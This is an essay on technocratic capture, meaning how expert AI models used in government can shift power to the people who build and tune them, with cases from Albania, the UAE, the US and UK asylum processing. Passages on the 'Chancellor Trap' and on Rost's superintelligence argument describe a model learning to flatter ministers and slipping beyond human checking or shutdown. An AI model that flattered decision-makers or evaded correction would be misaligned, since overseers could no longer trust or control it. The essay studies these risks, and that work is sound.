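# Technocratic capture in government by expert AI models: the risks, the safeguards and the evidence on whether they hold

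## Rule by experts, rule by models and the meaning of capture

Technocratic capture is an unauthorised shift of real public power to the people who build, tune, supply or interpret expert AI models. An expert model here means an AI system that a government uses because it expects the system to judge certain public questions at least as well as a human specialist. Such questions include which tax returns look fraudulent and which bid for a road contract is best. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues note in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI already informs the decisions of courts and bureaucracies. Most of the vocabulary for debating this comes from a much older dispute over human experts.

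### From technocracy to technocratic capture

Technocracy is government in which authority rests on expertise rather than on election or consent. Pure cases are rare, and the usual example of a partial one is an independent central bank. Its economists set interest rates, and voters cannot remove them for setting rates too high, but their authority comes from a law that the legislature passed and can repeal.

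Epistocracy is rule by those who know more. The idea concerns who should hold any political power, including the vote, so John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes is epistocratic but not technocratic. The philosopher David Estlund pictured an epistocracy as a stable elite with power over every public decision. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, another philosopher, used a broader definition, under which a system is epistocratic if it favours a group for knowing better, even if only on a few decisions or for a while.

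The looser version can include machines, as John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* shows. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean governance organised by algorithms that limit how far people can take part in decisions or understand them. He does not mean computers that seize control of a government and run it for their own benefit. The term comes from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who distinguished three systems by what constrains people's actions: prices in a market, laws and regulations in a bureaucracy, and algorithms in an algocracy. Real institutions mix all three. Danaher uses the word neutrally, but he thinks the trend towards algocracy threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

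Capture happens when a public institution comes to serve the interests of a narrow group that it ought to regulate or stay independent of. The textbook case is a railway regulator that ends up protecting the railways from competition. Technocratic capture is related, and an invented example shows how it differs from other ways of gaining public power.

Suppose the law lets a transport minister repeal outdated safety rules. Haulage companies that want a rule gone can lobby the minister, who knows who is asking and can refuse. If a group of officers occupies the ministry and issues its own decrees, that is a coup, and everybody can see that they have broken the law. Now suppose the ministry licenses a model to rank 5,000 rules by how heavily they burden the economy, and every quarter the minister signs the repeal of the top 200. The ranking depends on how many hours of paperwork count as much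 as one prevented injury. Nobody at the ministry thought to set that number, so an engineer at the supplier picked a default. Nobody has bribed or threatened anyone, and the minister's legal powers haven't changed, but the choice that settles which rules survive was made by an engineer whom no voter, parliament or minister asked to make it.

If the minister had set the exchange rate and published it, the same 200 repeals would be a policy, perhaps a bad one, and voters would know whom to blame. Technocratic capture also differs from ordinary capture in that the engineer need not gain anything, though suppliers and industries may well find ways to gain from it.

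SweetREX, a real AI tool for cutting US federal regulations, comes fairly close to the example. The advocacy group Public Citizen traces it to Christopher Sweet, an associate of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit. By Public Citizen's account, the tool could pick out rules to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of public comments and draft the final rule, with human approval at the agency's discretion. It was still in development in August 2025. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, treats its use at the housing department and the consumer finance regulator as a sign of a wider conflict: private contractors develop many of the government's AI systems, and the law on buying software requires much less transparency than the law on making rules.

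This is not a straightforward case of technocratic capture, because someone with authority set the goal. An elected president had told agencies to rescind rules that their heads deem unlawful, and SweetREX's criteria derive from that instruction. But the instruction leaves open who turns "unlawful" into criteria a program can apply to thousands of pages of regulation, and whether the agency head ever looks at those criteria.

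### Delegating to someone who knows more

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. One person (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent), knows less about the task than the agent does, and cannot check everything the agent does. For example, if a roofer says that forty tiles need replacing to fix a leak, the homeowner has no good way to tell whether ten would be enough. Even an honest roofer may replace more than necessary, because he likes to do a thorough job and the homeowner is paying.

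In a democracy, voters delegate power to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to officials. Much of administrative law exists to keep officials accountable for how they use that power. They have to give reasons for their decisions, keep records and declare their interests, and they can lose their posts.

An expert model adds another step of delegation, and it puts the ministry at a disadvantage in two ways. The supplier knows more than the ministry about how it trained and adjusted the system. If the model is as good as hoped, it can also supply knowledge of the subject that the ministry's staff lack, which was the reason for using it. So checking the model gets harder as the case for delegating to it gets stronger. The usual remedies don't fully carry over either, because a model has no salary or pension to lose. Any penalty has to fall on the supplier or on the official who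 relied on the model.

### Four degrees of reliance

How much all this matters depends on what happens to the model's output once it exists. There are roughly four possibilities.

1. The model informs. It sorts or summarises material, and a person forms the view. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each public comment on a proposed rule supports it, opposes it or is neutral, as Lee reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).
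2. The model recommends. It proposes a course of action, and a person accepts or rejects it. This is the role that the United Arab Emirates has given to an AI adviser for its cabinet.
3. The model decides unless stopped. It acts by default, and a person can step in. Danaher imagines a tax authority whose system sifts financial data all day and issues court summonses automatically, while officials keep the choice of whether to follow through.
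4. The model decides alone. No official looks at the decision before it takes effect. Danaher's example of an automated bureaucracy is a facial recognition system that Massachusetts used to revoke driving licences. A driver may be able to appeal against such a revocation afterwards, but that is different from an official having weighed it first.

Danaher himself takes three categories from the debate about military drones: a human can be in the loop, on the loop or out of it. "In the loop" covers the first two degrees above. They are worth separating because a minister who reads a summary still has to make up her mind, but needs a reason to reject a recommendation. A draft law or regulation counts as a recommendation because it is a fully worded proposal.

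People may also have less control over a system in practice than they do on paper. Some systems rely on factors too complex for anyone to explain in terms people can understand, and Danaher points out that people in or on the loop of such a system may be poorly equipped to second-guess it.

### What governments were running by late 2026

Governments announce AI systems well before putting them into operation, and Albania is the clearest case. Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026) recounts that the country's AI "minister", Diella, began as a chatbot at the National Agency for Information Society, built on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, before the government made it a minister. Its mission was to fight corruption in public procurement. On Diella's first anniversary in September 2026, the agency that developed it was under investigation for alleged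 bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

Diella has the title of minister, but by the government's own account most of its procurement work is still to come. In a speech that appears in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, published by the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency, Prime Minister Edi Rama said that the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella would assemble a file on every bidding company from more than 40 public registers and oversee the technical specifications, the price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Rama said that it was "being prepared" for this. The government's summary of the plan adds that humans will still make the decisions. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, Delina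 Ibrahimaj, announced a goal of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, at a ceremony where the state's central purchasing body signed a support agreement with a United Nations agency.

The United Arab Emirates went further on 2 September 2026, when its cabinet approved the launch and use of a Cabinet AI Adviser System. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) describes 32 specialised AI assistants that are to analyse policies, legislation and strategies, estimate their effects, review what other countries do and make recommendations. They are also to work with ministers around the clock to follow up decisions. This was only an approval, but two weeks later the government of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, used an agentic AI platform, meaning one that can carry out tasks by itself, in a meeting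 of its decision-making Executive Council for the first time. According to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026), AI tools shaped the discussion of major public programmes there.

The federal government has yet to carry out its larger plan, which is for agentic AI to transform half of all government sectors, services and processes within two years. The prime minister first announced that target in April 2026. In late November the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, and the government named the first 17 companies and organisations to join it, as Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap* (2026). The strategy includes AI training for 80,000 federal employees and a 90 per cent improvement in the quality and accuracy of government output, which is hard to interpret without knowing how accuracy is measured now. At least 90 per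 cent of the agentic systems are to run on secure government infrastructure, which helps protect the data but does not determine who tunes the models.

In the United States, AI entered federal rulemaking through lower-level tasks. Agencies have used it for years to translate documents, analyse data and categorise public comments, and the Department of Transportation now has an agentic tool that sorts comments and detects their sentiment. Treasury has reported a more ambitious tool that can identify regulations for rescission and draft regulatory documents. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) cites this as one of many such self-reported uses.

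The fullest account of AI drafting is a January 2026 report by the news organisation ProPublica, based on agency records and interviews with six staff members. It describes a Department of Transportation plan to write regulations with Google's Gemini. More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration in December, and one recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. One employee came away with the impression that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, "We want good enough." He wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

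By then the department had only used AI to draft one aviation rule, not yet published, according to a staff member briefed on it. Two administration technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a government-wide effort, and one of them attributed it to marketing. Lawyers from the policy group Governing for Impact, writing on Notice & Comment, think the proposals nonetheless make a "maximalist vision" achievable, in which a model finds the rule to change, selects the change, and writes the justification and the rebuttals to public objections, and officials approve the result with little scrutiny. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), the journalist Newhouse describes mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

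France is probably more typical than any of these. At the prime minister's request, three state inspectorates reviewed AI across the French administration, conducting more than 120 interviews. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026) describes a period of "widespread testing". The state's digital directorate counted more than 140 AI products, but some ministries had none and one had 74. Its general-purpose assistant was on trial, with testers capped at 10,000. Some of the gains are real. On one national feedback service, for example, staff who answer users' messages used an AI document search to cut the average response time from 19 days to three. These tools are modest, and nearly all of them are at the level of informing.

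Cunéo and colleagues estimate that up to 40 per cent of French public officials could be using AI without authorisation. The figure comes from a survey of local authority staff by an association of senior local managers, so it may not hold for the ministries. Still, it means that a count of official projects leaves out some of the reliance on AI, probably the part with the least supervision.

In the four countries, the new general-purpose systems inform, recommend and draft, but none has formal authority to make policy alone. The systems that do decide alone, like the one in Massachusetts, are older and each do one narrow task. If power is shifting, it is shifting within arrangements where a person still signs off on decisions.

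Governments and their critics mostly propose three safeguards. Human sign-off requires a named person to approve a model's output before it takes effect. An appeal lets an affected person challenge a decision and get it changed. In an audit, someone other than the operator examines how the system works and whether it follows the law.

All three safeguards need people with time to spare, and an IT official at the US Agriculture Department has already called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, 2026). Even a government that adopts all three can find that its ministers sign decisions they cannot judge, so it is unclear whether the safeguards keep power with the people who legally hold it.

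## Whether better judgement gives a right to rule

Keeping power with the people who legally hold it is worthwhile only if they ought to hold it. If an expert model would govern better than ministers do, a ministry that simply defers to it might be doing the right thing. Hardly anyone wants software to govern a whole country, but the argument for it is better than it sounds, and seeing where it fails helps to explain what is wrong with technocratic capture.

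### The case for AI technocracy

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, builds the case from three claims:

- A society should judge policies by its own fundamental values, and the first job of politics is to work out what those values are.
- It should then adopt the policies that do best by them.
- In some areas, AI can find better policies than people can.

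So AI should choose the policies in those areas. Sætra doesn't try to prove the last claim. He imagines a "magical decision box", a highly automated and opaque system that works, and asks whether anything would still be wrong with using it. Citizens and their politicians would keep setting the goals, and the machine would work out how to reach them.

One reason to expect AI to govern better is that human officials often pursue their own interests instead of the public's, and can only take in so much information. Politics also requires trading short-term effects against long-term ones, and Sætra thinks AI is good at problems of that kind. Gooen's essay *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* adds that AI could be more consistent and honest. Gooen's goal is an organisation that is 99.99 per cent reliable at avoiding corruption and lies. It would be hard to hold a team of twenty people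 to that standard, because few people would agree to constant surveillance, but engineers can design an AI system to be monitored constantly from the start.

Gooen wants AI to advise and watch leaders rather than replace them, and presents these as rough ideas. Nobody has measured 99.99 per cent honesty in any government. An honest program may not help much if the people around it are dishonest, as the alleged bid-rigging at the agency behind Albania's AI minister illustrates.

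The evidence that AI judges well is much stronger. As Danaher points out, algorithms had already proved better than human experts at prediction in certain fields. Forecasting world events is a good recent test, because it eventually becomes clear who was right. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, with questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

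This supports the competence claim for prediction, but governing takes more than prediction. A good forecaster can tell a minister how far a higher tobacco tax would reduce smoking. Forecasting skill can't settle whether that reduction is worth the extra burden on poor smokers.

Sætra considers five objections to his own proposal: people may need political activity in order to thrive, government without participation may lack legitimacy, machines are not moral beings and perhaps shouldn't decide about people's lives, nobody could follow the machines' reasoning, and nobody would be accountable. He concludes that none of them defeats it, so long as people control the direction of society and there are mechanisms for control and backup. He also warns of "AI creep", a process very close to technocratic capture, in which AI spreads almost unnoticed until a country has a technocracy that nobody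 designed or voted for. He sounds more cautious in *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, an interview for Pondering AI, where he accepts that democracies always contain some technocracy but advises against "trying to go all out".

### From expert to boss

The classic reply to rule by the wise comes from Estlund. Danaher lays out the argument that Estlund wants to resist:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge procedures by those outcomes.
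2. In any society, some people know better than others which outcomes these are.
3. If some people know better, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. So legitimate government is more likely when a knowledgeable elite is in charge.

Many democrats reject the opening premises of this argument. As Lippert-Rasmussen notes in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, some treat political questions as matters of taste, and others say that everybody knows the answers about equally well. Estlund thinks neither reply is conclusive. If gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust, and we all believe that some people have worse political judgement than others.

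Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, rejects the inference from knowing better to having authority, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows far more than her patient about whether to operate, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so it is tempting to treat expertise as a substitute for consent.

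Estlund denies that knowing better gives someone a right to rule, because people can reasonably doubt who the experts are. If it did, and one religion were true, its followers could rule everyone who honestly doubts it. He therefore requires a justification of political power to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which exclude, for example, the view that one's own race should rule the others. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he applies this to giving economists extra power. He argues that even if economists do know best, this does not entitle them to that power, because some reasonable citizens could doubt that they do.

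Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) doesn't oppose bosses as such. It accepts that a majority bosses people too, and argues that "What makes you boss?" can have a good answer, using the jury as a model. A jailer must not release a convict just because he privately thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict binds him because trials have some tendency to reach the truth, and people with very different outlooks can all see that they do. Likewise, a democracy has to do better than a coin toss, but it needn't be more accurate than every expert.

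Estlund's argument faces two serious objections. The first is that almost no political system is acceptable to every reasonable person, so critics say his test would rule out democracy along with rule by experts. His defence depends on which views count as qualified, and he leaves most of them unspecified. The second comes from the philosopher Jason Brennan, who argues, as Caplan reports in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, that uninformed and irrational voters shouldn't be allowed to vote. On this view, incompetence can disqualify people from power even if expertise doesn't entitle anyone to it. But this does little to justify rule by an AI, because any replacement for a disqualified minister still needs a right to hold the office.

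A model might do better on Estlund's test than a class of wise people. If a model beat human forecasters for ten years on questions whose answers anyone could check, doubting its forecasts would no longer be reasonable, though people would still disagree about how to use them. A good record is a reason for parliament to consult the model or give it a narrow task by law, but it doesn't entitle the model's supplier to anything parliament hasn't granted.

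### Opacity and secrecy

Danaher applies the structure of Estlund's worry to algorithms. He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedures, because caring only about results could justify cruelty to witnesses if it produced accurate evidence, and caring only about procedure could justify a respectful process that reliably ends in disaster. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. That reliance therefore threatens legitimacy, even when the results are good.

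He distinguishes opacity from the more familiar complaint about secrecy, which he calls hiddenness. Hiddenness is the covert collection and use of people's data without their consent. It threatens privacy, and courts know how to deal with it. In 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store customer data for up to two years. Opacity means that people can't understand the basis for a decision. A government could end secrecy by publishing all of a model's code and parameters, but a driver who had lost his licence would still not know why.

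Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers know roughly how the system works and why the company likes it, but they can't find anything without directions. He fears that public administration could similarly move from systems that are easy to follow to ones that aren't.

Danaher argues that a rough understanding of a system, such as knowing that it "finds likely tax evaders", is not enough. If the state is going to coerce people, they must be able to scrutinise the factors behind its decisions. This is hard because companies and agencies keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to explain, and new programs sit on top of older ones until no single person can follow the whole. Where the programmers do understand the system, Danaher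 thinks the result is rule by programmers, which has the problem that Estlund identified.

The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged people to fight such systems by politicising the issue and sabotaging them. Danaher doubts that this is practical, because the technology is everywhere and people rely on it daily. He also doubts that it is right, because an understaffed tax authority that refuses algorithmic help will miss evasion, leaving less money for public services. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky adds that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and suggests that privileged people may prefer human discretion because it favours them. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this argument, since programmers can build their biases into a system, but he thinks it makes outright resistance harder to justify.

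The other response is to keep the systems and find ways to keep people involved. Danaher examines four:

- Human review of the algorithm's output. If nobody can interpret the system, there is little to review. If specialists can, citizens and courts will depend on the specialists.
- Drugs or implants that improve human thinking. Modest improvements wouldn't be enough to follow a process that combines billions of data points.
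- Turning surveillance back on officials, so that citizens record what the authorities do. Recordings are data, and the problem is a lack of understanding.
- A personal AI assistant for every citizen. Most people would have to rely on somebody else to build it, and might end up deferring to it as well.

He allows that some combination might work. His doubts about the personal assistant are probably the most outdated, because AI can now explain documents as well as write them. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could translate technical material for courts, legislators and the public, identify the assumptions behind an agency's conclusion, and let outsiders question a huge record cheaply. That would make the material much easier to understand, but citizens would still have to trust whoever supplied the assistant.

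### Courts and central banks are opaque too

An obvious reply to Danaher is that most people can't follow a constitutional judgment or a central bank's economic model either, and few call those institutions illegitimate. Caputo's examples support this. A recent US revision that changed one number, the limit on fine particles in the air, took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble. Overseers get lost too, as Justice John Paul Stevens of the Supreme Court once admitted: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

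Danaher answers that deference to human experts is a compromise, not something to cherish, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. This answer isn't fully satisfying, because if legitimacy required each citizen to understand each decision, no modern state would have much of it.

Rost (2026) gives a better answer in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, arguing that delegating to a court or a central bank works because whoever delegates can monitor the institution, judge its performance and take the power back. This assumes "cognitive comparability", meaning that governors and governed have minds of roughly the same kind and power. Few citizens can read a court judgment closely, but journalists, other judges and the losing side's lawyers can.

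Rost drops that assumption and tests a hypothetical superintelligence with a limited governing role against six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut down the system, freedom from arbitrary power, limits on scope, and resilience under stress. It fails four of them. Better institutions might fix the problems with scope and resilience. The other two failures are harder to fix, because citizens couldn't follow the reasons for decisions and could never effectively contest a permanently superior power. Checks that normally back each other up would also weaken together, because they all depend on someone being able to oversee the system.

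This argument is about an extreme case, and the systems that governments used in 2026 aren't one. If anything, a tie with professional forecasters is evidence that AI and human judgement are comparable. But the assumption that they are comparable can fail in a narrow area long before it fails everywhere. For example, an official who can check one recommendation may be unable to check 5,000 within a few days.

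Rost also discusses a more hopeful theory from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't need to understand the authority's reasoning and can go by its track record, as most do with weather forecasts. Raz's theory may be the best philosophical basis for trusting an expert model, but it only works where people can judge the results for themselves. That is often impossible for a policy whose effects take twenty years to appear.

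Volkov (2025) challenges Danaher on different grounds in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, arguing that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. A benefits claimant who can't learn why her payments stopped is wronged because she has a right to contest the decision, whereas drivers aren't wronged by traffic lights whose timing they can't follow. This seems correct, and it improves on Danaher by directing attention to the particular right that an opaque system obstructs.

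Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant way, so standards made for human rulers apply to them with less force. This matters more for a government run entirely by algorithms than for a ministry that uses a model, because the ministry still owes the claimant an explanation, however it reached its decision.

### Values laundering

Sætra's defence depends on separating goals, which people set, from means, which the machine finds. Values laundering occurs when that separation breaks down and a choice between values looks like a technical finding. König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, draws on the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt to explain why this is a persistent risk. AI optimises goals that somebody has defined in advance, and much of democratic politics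 is arguing about what the goals should be.

A hypothetical benefits office receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its model gives each claim a probability of fraud, and the office accuses everyone whose claim scores above a cut-off. If the office lowers the cut-off, it catches more fraud but also accuses more honest people.

| | Cautious cut-off | Aggressive cut-off |
|---|---|---|
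| Claims flagged | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Frauds caught | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Frauds missed | 1,000 | 400 |
| Honest people accused | 500 | 4,400 |

With the aggressive cut-off, the office catches 600 more frauds but accuses 3,900 more honest people, or 6.5 for each extra fraud caught. That cut-off is better only if missing a fraud is more than 6.5 times as bad as accusing an honest person. In general, if missing a fraud is *w* times as bad as accusing an honest person, the office should flag a claim when its probability of fraud is above 1/(1 + *w*).

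Suppose an analyst has to set *w*. A missed fraud costs the office £3,000, and a false accusation costs it £200 in staff time. That makes *w* 15, and the aggressive cut-off is clearly better. But the £200 leaves out the harm to the person accused, who may fall behind on rent while the office investigates. If that harm is worth £800, a false accusation costs £1,000, *w* falls to 3, and the cautious cut-off is better. If the analyst uses the £200 figure, the report to the minister may state only that the model's "optimal threshold" is about 6 per cent, without revealing that somebody valued the claimants' distress at zero.

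The cautious cut-off gets 98.5 per cent of claims right and the aggressive one 95.2 per cent, but choosing between them on accuracy is also a value judgement, because it treats a missed fraud and a false accusation as equally bad. A better model would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but as long as it makes any, somebody has to decide how to trade one kind against the other.

Human fraud inspectors make the same trade-off, usually without noticing, and two inspectors in the same office may make it differently. With software, someone has to set a cut-off, which a minister could then publish and defend. So a model can make the choice more open, but only if someone asks what assumptions the cut-off is based on.

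### What citizens accept

Public acceptance affects whether a government can use an AI system without a backlash, but it doesn't make the system legitimate in Estlund's sense, since a majority might welcome a system that wrongs a minority. Much of the experimental evidence on acceptance comes from Germany and predates ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so opinion may have changed since.

König surveyed 1,115 people from an online panel representative of Germans aged 18 to 74. They rated six uses of AI, from routine paperwork to taking decisions in place of politicians, on a five-point scale. Only routine administrative tasks scored above the midpoint on average, and support fell as the AI's authority grew. About 10 per cent gave a score of three or more to the uses that would replace politicians.

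People who wanted experts to run politics were no keener on AI than anyone else, perhaps because they had human experts in mind. Support for replacing politicians with AI was higher among people who thought politics should simply give citizens what they want, and among those happy to leave politics to professionals. It was lower among people committed to pluralism and open argument. Support for more modest uses depended most on how people felt about AI in general.

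These results appear to conflict with surveys by IE University in Spain, in which about half of Europeans approved of giving parliamentary seats to an AI. As König points out, the question also included reducing the number of members of parliament, and some people may have liked only that part.

In an experiment in April 2019, researchers gave 572 members of a German volunteer panel one of three accounts of how the European Union might divide its budget, in which politicians decided, an AI decided, or an AI made proposals for politicians to approve. On five-point scales, participants rated the AI acting alone 0.49 points lower than politicians acting alone on how much say citizens had, and 0.35 points lower on whether the process was fair and appropriate. They also rated it lower on reaching the budget's goals, at 3.15 against 3.37, although the researchers had expected it to score higher.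 When politicians approved the AI's proposals, participants rated the process and its results about the same as when politicians acted alone. They still thought citizens had less say, by 0.26 points, though the score for politicians acting alone was already low, at 1.90 out of five.

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) used a similar design in *With AI through the energy crisis?* to study a more concrete problem, where to put wind turbines. They surveyed 1,205 Germans in July and August 2022. In one version an AI proposed the sites, and in the other a citizens' council did. A regional authority approved them in both. Respondents rated citizens' say in the decision 0.23 points lower in the AI version, but their ratings of the fairness of the process and its results did not detectably differ. Presenting energy supply as a matter of national security made no detectable difference either. German planners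 don't routinely use citizens' councils, so the gap in perceived say may be due more to the council than to the AI. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might have been smaller if they had compared the AI with an ordinary planning office.

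## How control passes to those who prepare the decision

The fairness ratings in the German experiments held up when people kept the final say, but a final say gives little control to someone who can't check what they are approving. The verification gap is the difference between what decision-makers approve and what they can check. The gap is wide when a minister signs off a 400-page file after reading a two-page summary.

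The size of the gap depends on choices that other people make before the file reaches the person who signs it. They decide which documents to fetch, how to rank the options, what the draft says and what counts as success. These choices are unusually well documented for British asylum decisions, because a digital rights group and two MPs spent months extracting information about them from the government.

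### An asylum claim from file to signature

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides who gets asylum. An official interviews the claimant, and a caseworker reads the transcript, looks up conditions in the claimant's country and writes a decision. Two AI tools now help with the reading. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. A policy search tool reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025, and a tool that summarises interviews followed in April 2026. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Asylum* that caseworkers cannot use the summarising tool to decide a claim.

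When a caseworker asks the search tool about the treatment of journalists in a country, the tool searches a library the Home Office chose, its own country notes, and summarises what it finds. If the notes leave out a critical report by a human rights group, the tool can't find it. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) says caseworkers are supposed to open the full note as well, and one who does may notice that the summary skipped a paragraph. Only an outside expert or the claimant's lawyer would notice that something is missing from the whole library, and the Home Office doesn't tell claimants that it has used AI.

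The interview summary is the closest thing to a draft. The Home Office controls the prompt (the model's instructions on what to include) and has refused to publish it. If the prompt made the summary list contradictions in the claimant's story before the account of persecution, a caseworker might be more suspicious of the whole claim, and nobody outside the department could tell why.

In the 2024 pilots, specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. About six of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey were not fully confident in the rest. The summaries gave no references to the transcript, which the Home Office called a "conscious decision of the tool designers" to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence might have had to search 50 pages for its source. Like the engineer who picked a default number in the transport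 ministry example, the designers made a technical choice that affected how well officials could do their job.

Ministers say caseworkers still read all the evidence, but *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) points out that nobody requires them to check the summary against the transcript. The claimant would be best placed to spot an omission, but she never sees the summary and can only correct the record of the interview. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that mistakes are also more likely when the interviewee's first language isn't English.

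Sometimes a model shapes the record before a reviewer sees it. In November 2025, US federal judge Sara Ellis criticised immigration agents in the Chicago area for using ChatGPT to write use-of-force reports (Fortune, 2025). In such a case, a reviewer who went back to the original record would find only more of the model's text.

Neither asylum tool ranks options, but another Home Office system, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), does something close to it. It picks out migrants and recommends what officials should do next, including in deportation and bail cases. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that the system produces recommendations using rules that include or exclude certain conditions, so it may be fairly simple by 2026 standards.

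The Home Office's system still makes it easier for officials to accept a recommendation than to reject one. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office won't say exactly which decisions the system covers because it says migrants would "game" it. Even if an official notices a strange recommendation, the migrant may not know that the system made one.

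The last choice is how to measure success. The Home Office's headline figure for the summaries is time saved. Caseworkers using the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. They logged these times themselves. The quality of decisions was similar with and without the tool, though the samples were small. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, observes that the time saved would have been spent reading the transcript. Some of the saving could come from caseworkers reading faster because the summary gives them a good overview, but if they are skipping pages, they are relying on the summary in place of the record.

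Since the rollout, the department's specialists have checked 203 summaries, and 45 failed. They score each one on five criteria, including whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score on that criterion can't make a summary fail. So a summary could omit the claimant's account of torture and still pass if the specialist found it consistent and useful for getting oriented. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls this kind of mistake the "oversight fallacy", in which people review the outputs although the important judgements are already in the objectives and measures.

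Experienced caseworkers are the most likely to notice if the summaries get worse, but there may be few of them. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, inspectors found that 882 decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2 per cent. Those who left had typically been in the job for about 11 months.

### The Chancellor Trap

Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that this pattern is much older than AI. In the trap, a ruler keeps the formal right to decide, but practical power moves to whoever routes the documents and drafts the replies, without anyone having to disobey the ruler. Niu finds three versions of the trap in Chinese imperial history and gives each a modern counterpart.

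At the Qin court in the third century BCE, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the others learned not to contradict him. An AI model trained on human ratings can learn a similar habit. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training rewards agreement, and a minister who asks the model whether her favourite policy will work may get a flattering answer.

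After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers to send military orders faster than the regular bureaucracy could. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If a report of a famine reached him only after he had approved a military campaign, it had no effect on his decision. Document retrieval plays a similar role in expert AI systems. A typical system converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, measures how close each document is to the question and passes only the closest few to the model, so the user never sees the documents that ranked just below those.

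The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to rule directly, which left the throne with far more paperwork than one person could handle. Secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could reject the slip, but he usually approved it. Niu compares the slips to AI drafts, because approving a draft is quicker than rejecting it and writing another.

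The Ming comparison is the most convincing because it also involves an overworked person who signs the decisions and is tempted to accept the default. The Qin comparison is weaker because Zhao Gao wanted to find out who would lie for him, whereas a model can start to produce flattery without anyone intending it.

Niu doesn't put the trap down to laziness. Quite apart from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other available information contradicts it, signing without checking can be a reasonable use of time. Suppose that checking a draft takes two hours, and that catching a mistake saves the office 20 hours of later work. Checking then pays only if more than one draft in ten contains a mistake. If the model gets 5 per cent wrong, the office saves time by signing everything, and 50 bad decisions go out in every 1,000. (This ignores the harm to the people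 affected, like the analyst's £200 figure for a false accusation.)

If an update raised the error rate to 15 per cent, checking would be worthwhile again, but the office would not know this, because it learns the error rate only by checking.

### Fewer failures or better-hidden ones

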